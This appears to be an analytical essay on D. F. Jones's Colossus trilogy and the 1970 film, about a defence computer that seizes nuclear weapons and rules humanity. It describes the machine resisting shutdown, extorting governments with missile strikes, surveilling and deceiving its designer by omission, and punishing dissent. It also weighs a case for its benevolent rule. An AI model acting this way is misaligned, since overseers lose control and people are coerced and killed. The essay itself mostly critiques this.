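# D. F. Jones's "The Fall of Colossus" (1974): humanity under a ruling supercomputer

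## How the computer came to power: the 1966 novel, the 1970 film and the sequel

*The Fall of Colossus* (1974), by the British writer D. F. Jones, is the second novel in a science fiction trilogy about Colossus, an American defence computer that takes control of the world's nuclear weapons and uses them to rule mankind. Writers on artificial intelligence now call this an AI takeover, in which an AI system gains lasting control over human affairs against the will of the people who made or ran it. Colossus comes to power in the first book, *Colossus* (1966). *The Fall of Colossus* begins five years into its rule and ends with the computer's destruction, and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977) follows the consequences.

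Dennis Feltham Jones was a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War who lived in Cornwall and published his first novel, *Colossus*, in his late forties. His publisher Hachette's biography, *D. F. Jones*, gives his birth year as 1917, while other biographical notes give 1918. He died in 1981.

### Handing over the missiles

In *Colossus* the United States and Canada have merged into the United States of North America, or USNA, and the new state has built a computer in the Rocky Mountains to run its nuclear defence. According to Mark Yon's 2015 SFFWorld review, *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, the machine took ten years to plan and build. Yon quotes the case for it, which is that it "shows no fear, no hate, no envy", has no temper to lose, and cannot act unless there is a threat. The last assurance is weaker than it sounds, since the machine also decides what counts as a threat. Colossus takes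 in the intelligence agencies' reports and nearly every line of communication in the country, so it ought to judge an attack faster, and on fuller information, than any president could.

Colossus's designer, Professor Charles Forbin, is a cyberneticist in his early fifties who has misgivings about giving any machine absolute military power. The President is glad to be rid of the burden. Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, retells an exchange in which a worried colleague suggests banning *Frankenstein* for scientists, and Forbin answers that it should be required reading for non-scientists. In the speech that Kirkus Reviews (1967) quotes, the President tells the world that its defence "has been the responsibility of a machine" since eight o'clock that morning. Once Colossus is running, nobody can touch it or switch it off.

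The rest of the plot depends on that missing switch. Yon's review finds the setup a little weak, because such a project would now come with years of testing and numerous safeguards. In the novel, Colossus has no safeguards because they would make it vulnerable. This reasoning has some merit, since an enemy could disable a deterrent by getting at the few officials able to shut it down. But it also means that the machine's owners can't shut it down themselves, and they soon have reason to regret that.

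### From the link to world control

Colossus first surprises its makers with the teletype message "FLASH THERE IS ANOTHER MECHANISM". The other mechanism is Guardian, a defence computer built by the Soviet Union. Each computer asks its makers for a direct connection to the other, and both governments agree. The machines start with mathematics and are soon trading scientific theories that nobody on either side knew. Jack Fisher, a mathematician and one of Forbin's senior colleagues, realises from a printout that they have taken the theory of gravitation further than any human physicist has. By then the exchange is running too fast for people to monitor.

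The President and the Soviet leader now worry about military secrets and agree to cut the link. Both computers demand it back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither machine will shoot the missiles down until the leaders restore the link. The leaders give in. The computers destroy the missiles in flight, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

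In practice the takeover happens here, well before Colossus announces it. The governments' one hold over the machines was the connection between them, and they have just learned the consequences of cutting it. A series of smaller surrenders follows. Colossus has the Moscow–Washington hotline tapped, the last private line between the two capitals. It has Forbin watched by cameras and microphones at all times. On Guardian's orders, Soviet agents execute and behead Academician Kupri, who built Guardian, for "anti-machine activities".

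Kupri and Forbin have already agreed to disable the warheads a few at a time during routine maintenance. Forbin is under surveillance, so to keep in touch with the plotters he persuades Colossus, which has no knowledge of its own about sex, that humans need it regularly. Colossus then allows him private visits from a colleague, Dr Cleo Markham, who carries the messages. They only pretend to have an affair at first, but it becomes real.

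Colossus meanwhile tells the world that it has assumed control. It orders Forbin to build an even more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight, off the south coast of England, and the island's inhabitants must leave. Forbin is arguing with the machine about its plans for improving humanity when news arrives of a nuclear explosion at a USNA missile silo. Colossus has found the sabotage. Summaries of the novel differ on whether it sets off the doctored warhead itself or hits the silo with a Soviet missile, but they agree that it destroys Los Angeles as punishment.

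In the novel, nobody votes for Colossus, and any persuasion comes only after the takeover is complete. People obey Colossus because it controls the missiles, which one government handed over for reasons that looked sound at the time. Yon doubts that the world's powers would ever accept rule by a machine for the greater good, which is probably right, but the plot doesn't depend on their acceptance.

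### The film

Universal Pictures released its adaptation in 1970. Joseph Sargent directed it from a script by James Bridges, with Eric Braeden as Forbin and Susan Clark as Cleo. Braeden, born Hans Gudegast, changed his name for this film after the Universal executive Lew Wasserman told him that nobody with a German name would star in an American picture. The computers on screen were real. The Control Data Corporation lent the production $4.8 million worth of equipment in return for showing its name on screen, and the studio heated and dehumidified the sound stage to protect the equipment.

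The film premiered in New York on 4 April 1970, although SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* dates it to 1969. It opened to the public there in May, without publicity, under the title *The Forbin Project*. Universal left *Colossus* out of the title to avoid confusion with the Hercules films of the strongman actor Steve Reeves. The film did poorly, and the studio withdrew it and tried again in Los Angeles in August with *Colossus* back in the title. By October it had taken $308,828 at the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked, against a budget of $2 million.

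Bridges kept the novel's main events (the handover, the discovery of Guardian, the link, the missiles, the feigned affair and the failed sabotage) but changed many details. The country is the ordinary United States. The teletype message becomes "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM". When the leaders cut the link, Colossus intercepts the Soviet missile in time, but the American one destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. The two governments cover it up, the Soviets with a story about a meteorite. The new computer complex will be built on Crete, which requires moving half a million people.

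The sabotage in the film is more elaborate than in the novel. The two governments draw up a three-year plan to replace the missiles' detonation triggers with fakes. One of the programmers also proposes to overload Colossus with a doctored test program. The overload fails, and Colossus has the programmers responsible shot outside their workplace. The trigger replacement seems to go unnoticed, and it speeds up when Colossus orders both arsenals re-aimed at the countries it does not yet control, which gives the crews an excuse to open the missiles. Jones's plotters avoid every line the computer might hear and send their messages by courier, whereas the film's officials discuss the plan in the White House Situation Room, among telephones to which Colossus has access.

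In the film's closing scene, Colossus reveals that it has been watching the whole time. Speaking through a synthesised voice in a worldwide broadcast, it names itself the voice of "World Control" and offers mankind a choice between "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead". It then sets off two of the tampered missiles where they stand, killing thousands, to teach people not to interfere. RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes the machine as saying, "The object in constructing me was to prevent war." Colossus adds that it has attained this object and will not permit war, which it calls wasteful and pointless.

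SF Encyclopedia describes the computer as one that "develops ambitions of its own". In the broadcast, however, Colossus presents itself as still doing the job it was built for, having dropped only the assumption that its builders would stay in charge. Its own account is not the best evidence of its motives, and the film leaves room for both readings. The speech does make Colossus harder to argue with, because everything it says about war is true.

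The film came out four years before *The Fall of Colossus* and covers none of its plot. It ends with Colossus victorious, and includes neither the religion that grows up around the computer nor the resistance that destroys it with help from Mars.

### "Never!" and "Never?"

The novel and the film end with nearly the same exchange. In the novel Forbin, in anguish over Los Angeles, asks Colossus to kill him. The computer refuses and predicts that he will come "to respect and love me", as Dellinger quotes it, and that other people will too. At the end of the film's broadcast scene, Colossus says that freedom is an illusion, that it is better for people to live under Colossus than under one another, and that in time Forbin will regard it "not only with respect and awe, but with love". Forbin answers "Never!" in both versions, and the film ends there.

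At least one plot summary reports that the novel follows Forbin's "Never!" with a final word, "Never?", which would turn his vow into an open question. The support for this is thin. Dellinger's account stops at "Never!" In *Re: A Wicked Remark from Arthur C. Clarke* (2001), a mailing list contributor remembered after thirty years that the book closed on a single word in the author's own voice, and asked whether anyone had a copy to check. The archived message has a blank where the word should be. The memory fits the reported ending, because a doubting "Never?" makes more sense from the narrator than from Forbin, who has just said the opposite. Nothing contradicts the reported ending and it is probably right, but confirming it would require a copy of the novel.

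The sequel, *The Fall of Colossus*, opens five years later. Colossus has replaced itself with the more powerful computer on the Isle of Wight, also called Colossus, and a movement called the Sect worships it as a god. Dellinger says that its predictions about human reactions "seem to have come true". Forbin has married Cleo and lives on the island with her and their two-year-old son. He serves the computer as its Director of Staff and, according to *A review by markk*, a reader's review, has reconciled himself to its rule.

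Forbin is reconciled to Colossus's rule, but it is less clear whether he loves Colossus, and he despises the Sect. Cleo hates Colossus and belongs to the Fellowship, the secret resistance. The prediction that people would come to love Colossus has therefore proved truer of mankind at large than of the household that first heard it, and much of the sequel's plot comes from that difference.

### Breaks in continuity

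The dates in the two books conflict, and Jones does not seem to have reread the first before writing the second eight years later. *Colossus* takes place in the 1990s, though the date has to be inferred. The President calls Bertrand Russell a philosopher "of this century", a character places the physicist Fred Hoyle's work on gravitation in the sixties, "over thirty years ago", and the Tunguska explosion of 1908 is about ninety years in the past. *The Fall of Colossus* is supposedly set five years later, but it repeatedly places the story in the second half of the twenty-second century. Dellinger assigns the whole trilogy to that period, which doesn't fit the first book.

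Cleo is thirty-five in *Colossus* and twenty-eight in the sequel, though Forbin is in his early fifties in both. Guardian's full name also changes, from "Guardian of the Socialist Soviet Republics" to "Guardian of Democratic Socialism". Jones doesn't explain these inconsistencies, and they don't affect the plot, but small details in one book may not be a reliable guide to another.

### Publication and first reviews

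Rupert Hart-Davis published the first novel in Britain in 1966, and Putnam published it in the United States in January 1967, when Kirkus Reviews called its impact "stunning". Putnam also published the sequel in New York, according to the Texas A&M University Libraries catalogue record for *The fall of Colossus*. Author Wars' bibliographic listing, *The Fall of Colossus*, describes a 186-page hardcover priced at $5.95 and dates it to March 1974 from a code on the jacket. The Science Fiction Book Club made it a selection for June 1974, at $1.49 according to Author Wars. A Berkley Medallion paperback followed in February 1975, at 95 cents according to the same listing.

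At least three science fiction magazines reviewed *The Fall of Colossus*. According to Author Wars, Neal J. Conan reviewed it in *The Science Fiction Review* for April 1975, and an unsigned review ran in *Vertex* that July. The earliest review was by Richard E. Geis in *The Alien Critic*, a small quarterly that he edited and wrote much of himself. Geis (1974) began by reminding readers of the film, which suggests that he expected them to know the story from it. He then retold the whole plot, including the surprise ending, with mounting mockery, and complained especially about Jones's "incredible 'American' dialog". The complaint is fair, since even the American computer in the first book demands things "forthwith". His verdict was "Disgusting! Contemptible! I actually enjoyed it", and he attributed the enjoyment to a boyhood spent reading pulp magazines.

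## What Colossus's rule gives and what it takes

A benevolent tyrant rules without consent or appeal but aims at its subjects' good as it understands it. This definition excludes a machine that wants people dead. It also excludes an elected government that bans smoking, since voters can remove the government and courts can overrule it. In *The Fall of Colossus*, nobody can vote the computer out or appeal against it, but it doesn't want to be rid of mankind, and most people seem content to keep it. The difficulty is that Colossus understands some human needs very well and others hardly at all.

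### Peace, food and a short working week

Colossus's rule brings large benefits. By the novel's opening chapter, it has ended war, famine and poverty, and has moved the labour and materials that once went to armies into vast reconstruction projects. In a Goodreads review, Bhakta Jim gives the working week as 23 hours. Northern Rambler's review, *"The Fall of Colossus" by D. F. Jones*, lists disease among the problems Colossus has ended, but that can't be quite right, because Colossus's population policy has a separate category for the incurably sick.

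The Sea War Game provides an outlet for national rivalry. Crewless replicas of First World War battleships fight one another for an audience, and the game has replaced most sports. Another Goodreads reviewer, Neil, compares it to the Roman gladiators and thinks it keeps people from noticing their position in the world. It may also do some good by letting people cheer for a side without anyone dying.

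### What people pay for it

Colossus keeps a file on everyone and watches people through cameras, microphones and infrared sensors. Its staff must wear electronic badges. It has a secret police, and the penalty for anti-machine activity is beheading. According to the reviewer Anne Hamilton, the execution follows fifteen minutes after the evidence becomes irrefutable. Colossus has also wiped out "one or two centers of resistance" with nuclear missiles. Jones writes that most of mankind approved, with the indignation of people who are safe themselves.

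The population policy is the harshest of the published rules. Colossus sets a birth rate for each zone of the world, and a zone that exceeds it must surrender an equal number of its aged, incurably sick or insane "for disposal". The narrator remarks drily that the policy was not excessively popular, but that people could live with it if they were not old, ill or mad.

Hachette's description of the book also lists a ban on "art and abstract creation". The evidence for the ban is weak. The opening chapter doesn't mention it, and neither do the Goodreads reviewers who list the regime's cruelties. The closest support is Northern Rambler's report that the resistance complains that there has been no creative thought since the takeover. A ban would explain the complaint, but so would boredom, since according to the first edition's jacket there was soon nothing for people to do "but obey".

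### The Sect and its unwilling pope

The Sect, whose central belief is that Colossus is God, appeared shortly after the takeover. Jones's narrator partly defends this belief. A very large proportion of the world's 4.1 billion people, inside the Sect and outside it, think Colossus fits their idea of a god. It is remote and all-powerful, it rewards and punishes, and there is unusually strong evidence that it exists. The narrator argues that people want relief from loneliness and the fear of death from their gods rather than a good time, and that they expect some rough treatment in return. By this argument, people could worship Colossus whether or not it treated them well.

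The Sect worships Colossus as God, which makes Forbin, its chief human representative, something like a pope. Forbin doesn't belong to the Sect and finds both ideas ridiculous. Thousands of visitors a day arrive on the Isle of Wight by hovercraft, and the Sect has begun to call them pilgrims. When Forbin misjudges the time and crosses the entrance hall, women kneel to "Father Forbin" and ask him to intercede. Colossus has built him a palace that borrows from Versailles and the Vatican, but he has never stepped onto its balcony, a copy of the one at the Palazzo Venezia in Rome from which Mussolini addressed the crowds.

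The Sect's leader, Galin, is capable and ambitious, and Forbin is sure that he believes in the computer's divinity no more than Forbin himself does. Colossus neither encourages nor restrains the Sect, but it grants more and more of what the Sect asks for. Forbin suspects that it values the members as spies. They understand human emotion, which Colossus does not, so they can spot disloyalty that it would miss. If he is right, Colossus has little reason to care whether Galin's faith is real.

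Forbin's loyalty is less clear. At the end of the first book he swore he would never love Colossus. Five years later it awes and fascinates him, and he saves his contempt for its worshippers. Pam Baddeley, one of the book's harshest reviewers on Goodreads, says he now loves the machine and goes on loving it despite what it does to his family. Neil reports that Cleo sees Colossus as a greater threat to her marriage than Forbin's secretary, who has feelings for him. He complains that Jones never explores the bond between Forbin and Colossus in depth.

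Jones supplies some of the causes. After the takeover Forbin had a mental breakdown, and he and Cleo spent most of two years in a sealed room while she nursed him back to health. He then became the only person who talks privately with Colossus, in a room called the Sanctum, and he can argue with it and lose without coming to harm.

He can also believe what it tells him. Hachette calls Colossus "incapable of lies", but Jones says only that it has "never been known to utter a direct lie", and that it can be selective and can approach a subject obliquely. This leaves room for a good deal of concealment. In the film, for instance, Colossus watches the sabotage of its missiles for as long as it suits it and tells nobody. Still, even Cleo, who loathes the computer, accepts its word that it has put no microphones in her home. A scientist would understandably warm to a ruler like this. But a truthful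 ruler can still have bad aims, and Colossus has less need to lie than most because it controls every nuclear missile.

### An argument for obeying Colossus

A defender of Colossus could put the case for its rule in three steps:

1. Colossus prevents war and want better than governments did.
2. People are better off because of it.
3. Whoever makes people better off in this way may rule them without their consent.

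The claim about war and want holds up best. Colossus has kept more than four billion people free of war and famine for five years, which no human government has managed. But its record also includes Los Angeles and the nuclear strikes on the resistance, which are mass killings by the power that abolished war. The population caps may also be part of how Colossus ended famine. Jones doesn't spell this out in the opening chapter, but a population is easier to feed when its ruler limits its size and kills the surplus.

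Colossus's rule leaves some people better off and others worse off. Under the population caps, the old and the sick die to offset births that other people chose. In a Goodreads review, Christopher Willard calls this "arithmetical utilitarianism" and compares it to Ursula Le Guin's 1973 story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child. Colossus's subjects have nowhere to go, though, while citizens in Le Guin's story who can't bear the bargain leave the city.

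A defender can reply that the caps kill fewer people than a famine or a nuclear war would. This may be true, but it is a weaker claim than the one in the argument, because it means only that more people gain than lose, and the people who lose are killed. Many of those who put up with the policy because they are not old will eventually be old. It is also unclear why anyone has to die, since a computer with a file on every human being could presumably limit births instead.

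The remaining question is whether doing people good justifies ruling them without their consent. Authority without consent is plainly acceptable in some cases, such as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient or a parent pulls a child out of the road. But the patient and the child can't judge for themselves at that moment, and other people can hold the surgeon or the parent to account afterwards. The adults Colossus governs can judge for themselves, and no one can hold Colossus to account.

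Emergency is a better argument for Colossus's rule. If the alternative was nuclear war, a machine that prevented it might be worth accepting even if nobody voted for it, and Colossus offers mankind roughly this choice at the end of the film. But the emergency would justify only control of the missiles, and Colossus also controls birth rates and punishes dissent. By the second book the armies are gone, and the only known nuclear threat to people on Earth is Colossus itself.

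The argument also holds only if the ruler knows what makes its subjects better off. Colossus evidently isn't sure it does, because it has set up a research programme to find out.

### The Emotional Study Centres

At its Emotional Study Centres, Colossus experiments on people to learn how human emotion works. One experiment that Baddeley describes tests whether two lovers will give each other up for better jobs and more promising partners. Another tests whether a man will sacrifice his life to save the *Mona Lisa*. Baddeley calls the man an art lover, while Dellinger calls him an artist and says he does sacrifice himself.

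Colossus deserves some credit for recognising its own ignorance. Willard wonders why a machine that has stored all the information ever created makes so little use of what people have written about society. The same question applies to love, about which people have written an enormous amount. Colossus might answer that people exaggerate what they would give up for love or art, and that the only way to find out is to make them actually choose. This is a reasonable method, but because the choices are real, human researchers need their subjects' permission to use it.

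The result of the *Mona Lisa* experiment counts against Colossus's rule. Peace, food and short working hours keep people alive and comfortable, but this man gave up his life for a painting. He valued something that the usual case for Colossus leaves out, and Colossus learned of it through his death. If Hachette is right about the ban on art, Colossus had also outlawed new paintings before it knew why anyone cared about existing ones.

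Colossus has to experiment to learn what love is, so it can know only part of what is good for its subjects. It can see that hunger and bombs are bad for people without understanding love, and that might qualify it to guard the missiles and manage the harvest. But its authority extends to everything else as well. Human governments are often ignorant of what their subjects care about too, but they can find out because people can complain, refuse and vote. Colossus has closed off those channels and relies on informers and experiments.

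### Cleo on Tahiti

One of the centres, on Tahiti, exists to test a Roman legend in which the first Romans, lacking wives, carried off women from the neighbouring Sabines, and the women eventually took their captors' side. When the Sect arrests Cleo for her part in the Fellowship's plot, Colossus sends her to this centre for three months. Willard says that she would have been executed if she had not been Forbin's wife. At the centre, a man holds her captive and rapes her repeatedly, and she begins to grow attached to him.

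Many readers consider this the worst thing in the book, and they object to the narration as much as the events. Baddeley says that Jones presents Cleo's experience as true fulfilment for women. Bhakta Jim similarly thinks that Jones gives the women of this future full equality with men, believes it won't make them happy, and describes in the Tahiti chapters what he thinks would. Mark, who otherwise enjoyed the novel, calls the subplot "rather disgusting". Neil points to an early passage that describes women as emancipated and then gives them a lower status than men. The narrator shows a milder form of the same attitude in the opening chapter, crediting Cleo, an unusually good scientist, with the endearing "illogicalities of the female mind".

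Northern Rambler attributes such things to the mindset of the mid-1970s. Baddeley's comments imply that some readers must have found them unacceptable even then, which seems likely. According to these readers, the narrator endorses the idea that a victim comes to love her rapist, and that idea is false regardless of when the book was written.

The fault is Jones's, but the episode reveals something about Colossus even if one rejects everything the narrator says about women. Several reviewers mention Stockholm syndrome, the attachment that some hostages form to their captors. Cleo cannot leave, and one man decides how much she suffers, so attachment to him may be a way of surviving. The experiment is cruel, and it is also badly designed, because Colossus cannot tell such attachment from love while she is captive.

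Devotion to Colossus has the same problem. Colossus took mankind captive and then predicted that its captives would love it. The experiment on Tahiti repeats that situation with two people, whether or not Jones meant the parallel. Sect members who lose faith have no other ruler to turn to, and they risk beheading if they act on that loss. Meanwhile, the Sect gets more and more of what it asks for. Widespread worship is therefore weak evidence that people would freely choose Colossus.

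Some of the worship is sincere, as Forbin recognises, and a sincere believer may well accept Colossus's rule over himself. But he can't accept it for Cleo or for an old woman whose zone has had too many births, and he can't withdraw his acceptance later. Forbin's attachment is more sympathetic than Galin's service, but it grew out of imprisonment and a breakdown, so it is also poor evidence of consent.

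### Williamson's humanoids and Tegmark's dictator

A ruling machine gentler than Colossus could still take away people's freedom, as one does in Jack Williamson's earlier story "With Folded Hands", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947. Robots called humanoids arrive in a small town under a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They threaten nobody. They offer free trials, do every job better than people can, and ask a struggling seller of androids named Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for their care. When he refuses, one of them tells him, "You have no choice, really." Under their care, humanoids will do all the driving because it is too dangerous for human beings, and complete supervision of everyone will make a police force unnecessary.

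According to *The Humanoids*, Kirkus Reviews' notice of a later edition, the robots forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* describes how they operate on the brains of people who find this frustrating, removing the impulse to rebel and even the memory of rebellion. William H. Stoddard puts "benevolence" in quotation marks in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, an appreciation for the Libertarian Futurist Society, but the humanoids have a better claim to the word than Colossus does, because they would never surrender an old man for disposal. However, they would leave him nothing to do and could alter his mind if he objected, whereas Colossus at least leaves its opponents' minds alone until it catches them.

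In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a "benevolent dictator" among a dozen possible futures with advanced AI. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, summarizes it in one line as a future in which the AI governs strictly and openly, and "most people view this as a good thing". That summary could describe Colossus's world, but Tegmark's full account fits it less well. His dictator has ended poverty and disease, and everyone wears a bracelet that can watch, punish, sedate or execute its wearer. But it uses a subtle definition of human flourishing and divides the Earth into sectors to suit different tastes, including one for making and sharing art.

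Tegmark also imagines a "zookeeper", an AI that meets people's physical needs, keeps them safe and gives them enough stimulation to make them interesting to watch. Colossus partly resembles this zookeeper, with its full granaries, mock sea battles and experiments. But the people in Tegmark's zoo feel like zoo animals and lament it, while most of Colossus's subjects do not seem to mind.

Tegmark's dictator also came to power differently. Its makers gave up control only after they had worked out how to make it want a flourishing human society. Colossus's makers gave it the missiles and told it to prevent war. It had ruled the world for some time before it began to ask what people love, and by then it could force people to be its test subjects.

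## Ending the computer's rule, and what follows

People have no vote and no appeal under Colossus, so those who want to be rid of it have to destroy it. The Fellowship exists to do that. Its leaders are Cleo Forbin and Edward Blake, who both worked on the team that designed the first Colossus. Hachette says the Fellowship opposes the computer as "a force of evil". Blake is also Colossus's Director of Input, so he handles what goes into the machine. This position gives him a way to sabotage it, but at the start of the novel he has nothing to put in that would hurt it.

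### The message on the beach

Cleo takes her son and a radio to a secluded beach, where she receives a transmission from Mars. The Martians know that she belongs to the Fellowship. They offer to help destroy Colossus and tell her to come back the next day, and she returns with Blake. According to Dellinger, the Martians say they fear Colossus might extend its rule to their planet. They ask for a circuit diagram of one of the computer's input terminals and a sample of the information fed into it. Someone must then travel to St. John's in Newfoundland and to Central Park in New York to receive further transmissions.

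Blake obtains the material and passes it to Cleo, but the Sect arrests her almost at once, and Colossus sends her to Tahiti. Blake, now under suspicion, turns to Forbin, who knew nothing about the plot or his wife's part in it. He tells Forbin about the Martians and, in some detail, about what is happening to Cleo. Forbin agrees to help. He gets time off from Colossus, travels in disguise, transmits the diagram from St. John's, and goes to Central Park, where he receives a long mathematical problem that he can't understand.

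Back on the Isle of Wight, Forbin secretly gives Blake the problem, and Blake enters it into Colossus. Forbin is talking with Colossus when it starts making verbal errors. It becomes increasingly erratic and tries to warn him about a threat from outer space that it has been preparing to meet, but it breaks down before it can finish.

Willard quotes the novel's explanation that the problem, "in simple human terms", amounts to asking what happens when an irresistible force meets an immovable object. People can resolve that puzzle fairly easily. If some force can move everything, no object is immovable, so the two can't both exist and the question has no answer. Willard concludes that Colossus must have had "a fatal addiction to solving equations", which would be an odd weakness in a machine that outdid human physicists on gravitation.

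The Martians' requests suggest a better explanation. Someone who knows how an input terminal is wired and what its normal input looks like could design a problem that gets past what Geis calls the "censor circuits" and jams this particular machine. A reader on Goodreads' *Colossus and the Crab* page calls the problem a computer virus, which seems about right.

### Blake and the battleships

The rebels believe that Colossus's rule is wrong, that they can end it, and that people will be better off afterwards. They treat these as a single belief, but each could be true without the others.

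The rebels have a good case that Colossus's rule is wrong, given its population policy and experiments. They believed they could end it, but they were wrong until the Martians made contact. The first edition's jacket says that the rebels "haven't a chance", as Forbin knows better than anyone, and the sabotage in the first novel had ended with the loss of Los Angeles. But even if a ruler is wicked and the rebels know how to destroy it, its successor may be worse, and the novel introduces two candidates within a few pages.

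With Colossus out of action, Blake moves to seize power by threatening the world's capitals with the crewless battleships of the Sea War Game. Geis describes the result as a "necessary" human dictatorship for the transition, and remarks that transitions "seem to last a long time". Like Colossus, Blake holds cities hostage until people obey, though on a smaller scale. He also knows far less than Colossus did about how to keep billions of people fed.

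Even so, Blake would probably be an improvement on Colossus in that his rule would be easier to end. He will grow old and die, and his subjects could reasonably hope to overthrow him sooner, because he needs other people to carry out his orders and a battleship's guns do much less damage than a nuclear missile. Someone who thinks permanence was the worst thing about Colossus might accept some bad years under Blake to be rid of it, though few people would join a resistance if they expected this outcome.

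Blake is still gloating when Forbin tells him about the computer's warning. They ask for reports of unusual astronomical activity and learn that two objects have left the orbit of Mars and are heading for Earth. The novel ends with a repeated radio message: "Forbin, we are coming. Do not restart Colossus." The message implies that Forbin could restart Colossus and that the Martians have reason to fear it if he does.

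### Deciding without the facts

Decision theorists distinguish between risk, where the person choosing can put odds on the possible outcomes, and ignorance, where nobody can. The rebels act in ignorance because they are using a tool no human understands, supplied by a helper whose motives they can't check, against a ruler they don't know is protecting them.

The tool works as the Martians promised, but the rebels face worse problems. They could not have tested the tool beforehand, because testing it on Colossus would have been the attack.

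The Martians' motives matter much more. Their stated reason was plausible and may have been partly true, since Colossus really was preparing to meet them. But the rebels could infer little from it, because Martians planning an invasion could have given the same reason as Martians who were only afraid. The rebels could also have worked out on the beach that anyone able to destroy Colossus from another planet would probably be stronger than anyone left on Earth once it was gone. Humanity's safety therefore depended on the Martians' goodwill, and the only evidence of that was their own word.

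Lume Books, which publishes the trilogy, describes Forbin as having to decide "which threat is greatest", Colossus or the Martians, but in practice he has almost nothing to compare. Northern Rambler's *"Colossus and the Crab" by D. F. Jones* (2018) points out that he joins the plot because of what Colossus has done to his wife. His motive is understandable, but it is a poor basis for deciding the future of 4.1 billion people.

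Colossus is largely to blame for the rebels' ignorance of its defensive work. One of the novel's Goodreads reviewers noticed that the computer had been drawing large amounts of power for short periods and had ordered a memory store that seemed redundant. Preparations against Mars would explain both, but Colossus didn't tell even Forbin what they were for. Willard reports that when Forbin asks what it thinks, it replies that he wouldn't be able to understand. If Colossus had mentioned Mars, Forbin might have realized who was on the radio. It had some reason to keep quiet, since Forbin was married to a leader of the Fellowship, but it could hardly expect its subjects to take account of protection they had never heard of.

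The best case for acting anyway is that even a poor chance of ending a bad government may be worth taking if it would otherwise last forever. Colossus didn't age or need soldiers, so its rule couldn't end the way human tyrannies can, when the tyrant dies or the soldiers stop obeying. Every earlier plot had failed, and the Martians might never repeat their offer. Waiting for better information would have helped little, because Colossus controlled most of it. Waiting was also risky, because Colossus experimented on people and nobody knew what it would want to find out next.

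This is a good answer to the objection that the rebels should have waited for certainty. It is a less convincing defence of what they did, because it assumes that people could recover from whatever came after Colossus. They could probably have recovered from Blake. Conquest by something able to outwit Colossus might be as permanent as the rule it replaced, and extinction certainly would be. The rebels were also deciding for billions of people who had not asked to be rescued and mostly seemed content.

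They could at least have worked out beforehand how to bring the computer back. The original Colossus was still inside its mountain in Colorado, but Blake proposes using it only after the Martians have arrived.

### The objection to the Martians

Many readers think that the Martians are a cheat. On Goodreads, Michael Sypes calls their help a "deus ex machina", after the god whom Greek dramatists lowered onto the stage by crane to resolve the plot. Baddeley argues that all the characters are weaker because humans can't overturn Colossus without aliens. A reader of the third novel suspects that Jones had left himself no easy way out. That seems likely, since he had made Colossus unstoppable in the first book and had to find a way to stop it in the second.

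Jones's defenders can reply that he meant to show people as helpless. After five years of Colossus's rule, they can't free themselves, so any help has to come from somewhere the computer doesn't control. The Martians also differ from the god on the crane, who solves everybody's problems at the end of the play. They appear well before the end (Willard puts the beach scene about 82 pages into the electronic edition), and their help leaves the people who accept it worse off.

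The Martians' help can't be faulted as too convenient a rescue, because it isn't really a rescue. But that does much less to justify bringing Mars into a series that began as a Cold War thriller. Jones didn't need aliens to show that people were helpless, since the first novel had already done so. The Martians do give a sharper view of the rebels, who escape one superior intelligence by doing exactly what another tells them.

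### Half the oxygen

*Colossus and the Crab* (1977) begins as the Martians arrive. They appear as two black spheres that can change shape and read minds, and are in fact Mars's moons, Phobos and Deimos. They want half of the Earth's oxygen because radiation from the Crab Nebula, the remains of an exploded star, will kill them unless Mars has an atmosphere that can block it. Taking the oxygen would kill about a quarter of mankind, or roughly a billion people if the second novel's population figure still holds. According to one Goodreads reviewer, when Forbin protests, the Martians answer that they are not anti-Earth but pro-Martian.

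Readers have made fun of the science. Mars is too small to hold a thick atmosphere, and its rust-red soil is already full of oxygen. Another reviewer points out that there are only two Martians, who could simply stay on Earth.

The paperback's back cover raises the question of whether Forbin will prove to be "the universal Judas", and Hachette's *Colossus and the Crab* says that he "called upon invaders from Mars". Both are too hard on him. In the plot summaries, the Martians make the first approach, to Cleo. Forbin was reckless, but unlike Judas, he didn't know whom he was dealing with.

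The Martians restart the parts of Colossus that manage everyday life, while Forbin holds the world government together by what Dellinger calls "sheer bluff", letting people believe the whole computer is still running. Hachette instead describes chaos and rival factions. Both accounts may be true at different points in the book, but the bluff is more revealing because the rebels' best way to keep order is to pretend they never revolted.

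Forbin has little choice but to let the Martians build their oxygen-gathering machine, the Collector. A five-minute test devastates part of England. The Martians have punished Blake for his defiance with a mental attack that left him weak and humbled. He suggests reviving the original Colossus. He and Forbin's secretary, Angela, travel to Colorado, where a small team breaks into the mountain and gets the computer working. Colossus sides with the Martians. It argues that the Sun will eventually expand and swallow the Earth but not Mars, so mankind will need Mars as a refuge and the collection should go ahead.

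Astronomers expect the Sun to swell into a red giant in about five billion years. Colossus is therefore willing to let a quarter of the people now alive die for a refuge that nobody will need until then. The same reasoning is behind its population policy, but it is even harder to defend over this much longer period because there is so much time to find another way.

Forbin doesn't accept it. He takes command of the war-game battleships at Portsmouth, which Blake had used to threaten the world's capitals, and sets out to shell the Collector. While he is out of contact, Colossus tells Blake there may be a solution acceptable to both sides and regains control of the nuclear missiles. The Martians turn the Collector on the fleet but underestimate the range and power of its guns. Forbin destroys the Collector and dies in the attack.

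Colossus and the Martians then agree on a smaller Collector that will take the oxygen slowly enough for life on Earth to continue. In return, humans will be able to move to Mars when the Sun expands. Northern Rambler complains that somebody should have thought of this much earlier. That seems fair, since taking less oxygen over a longer time is an obvious compromise to propose early in a negotiation.

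### Colossus as guardian

Colossus buries Forbin, and people come to revere him as a legend. According to Dellinger, Colossus will remain humanity's guardian until humans learn enough to guard themselves.

The ending can be read as showing that Colossus was right. It foresaw the danger from Mars, the Martians thought it worth disabling before they came, and it obtained terms that Forbin could not. The Martians' need for oxygen had nothing to do with Colossus, so they would presumably have come even if it had never been built. The old governments might well have done worse against them.

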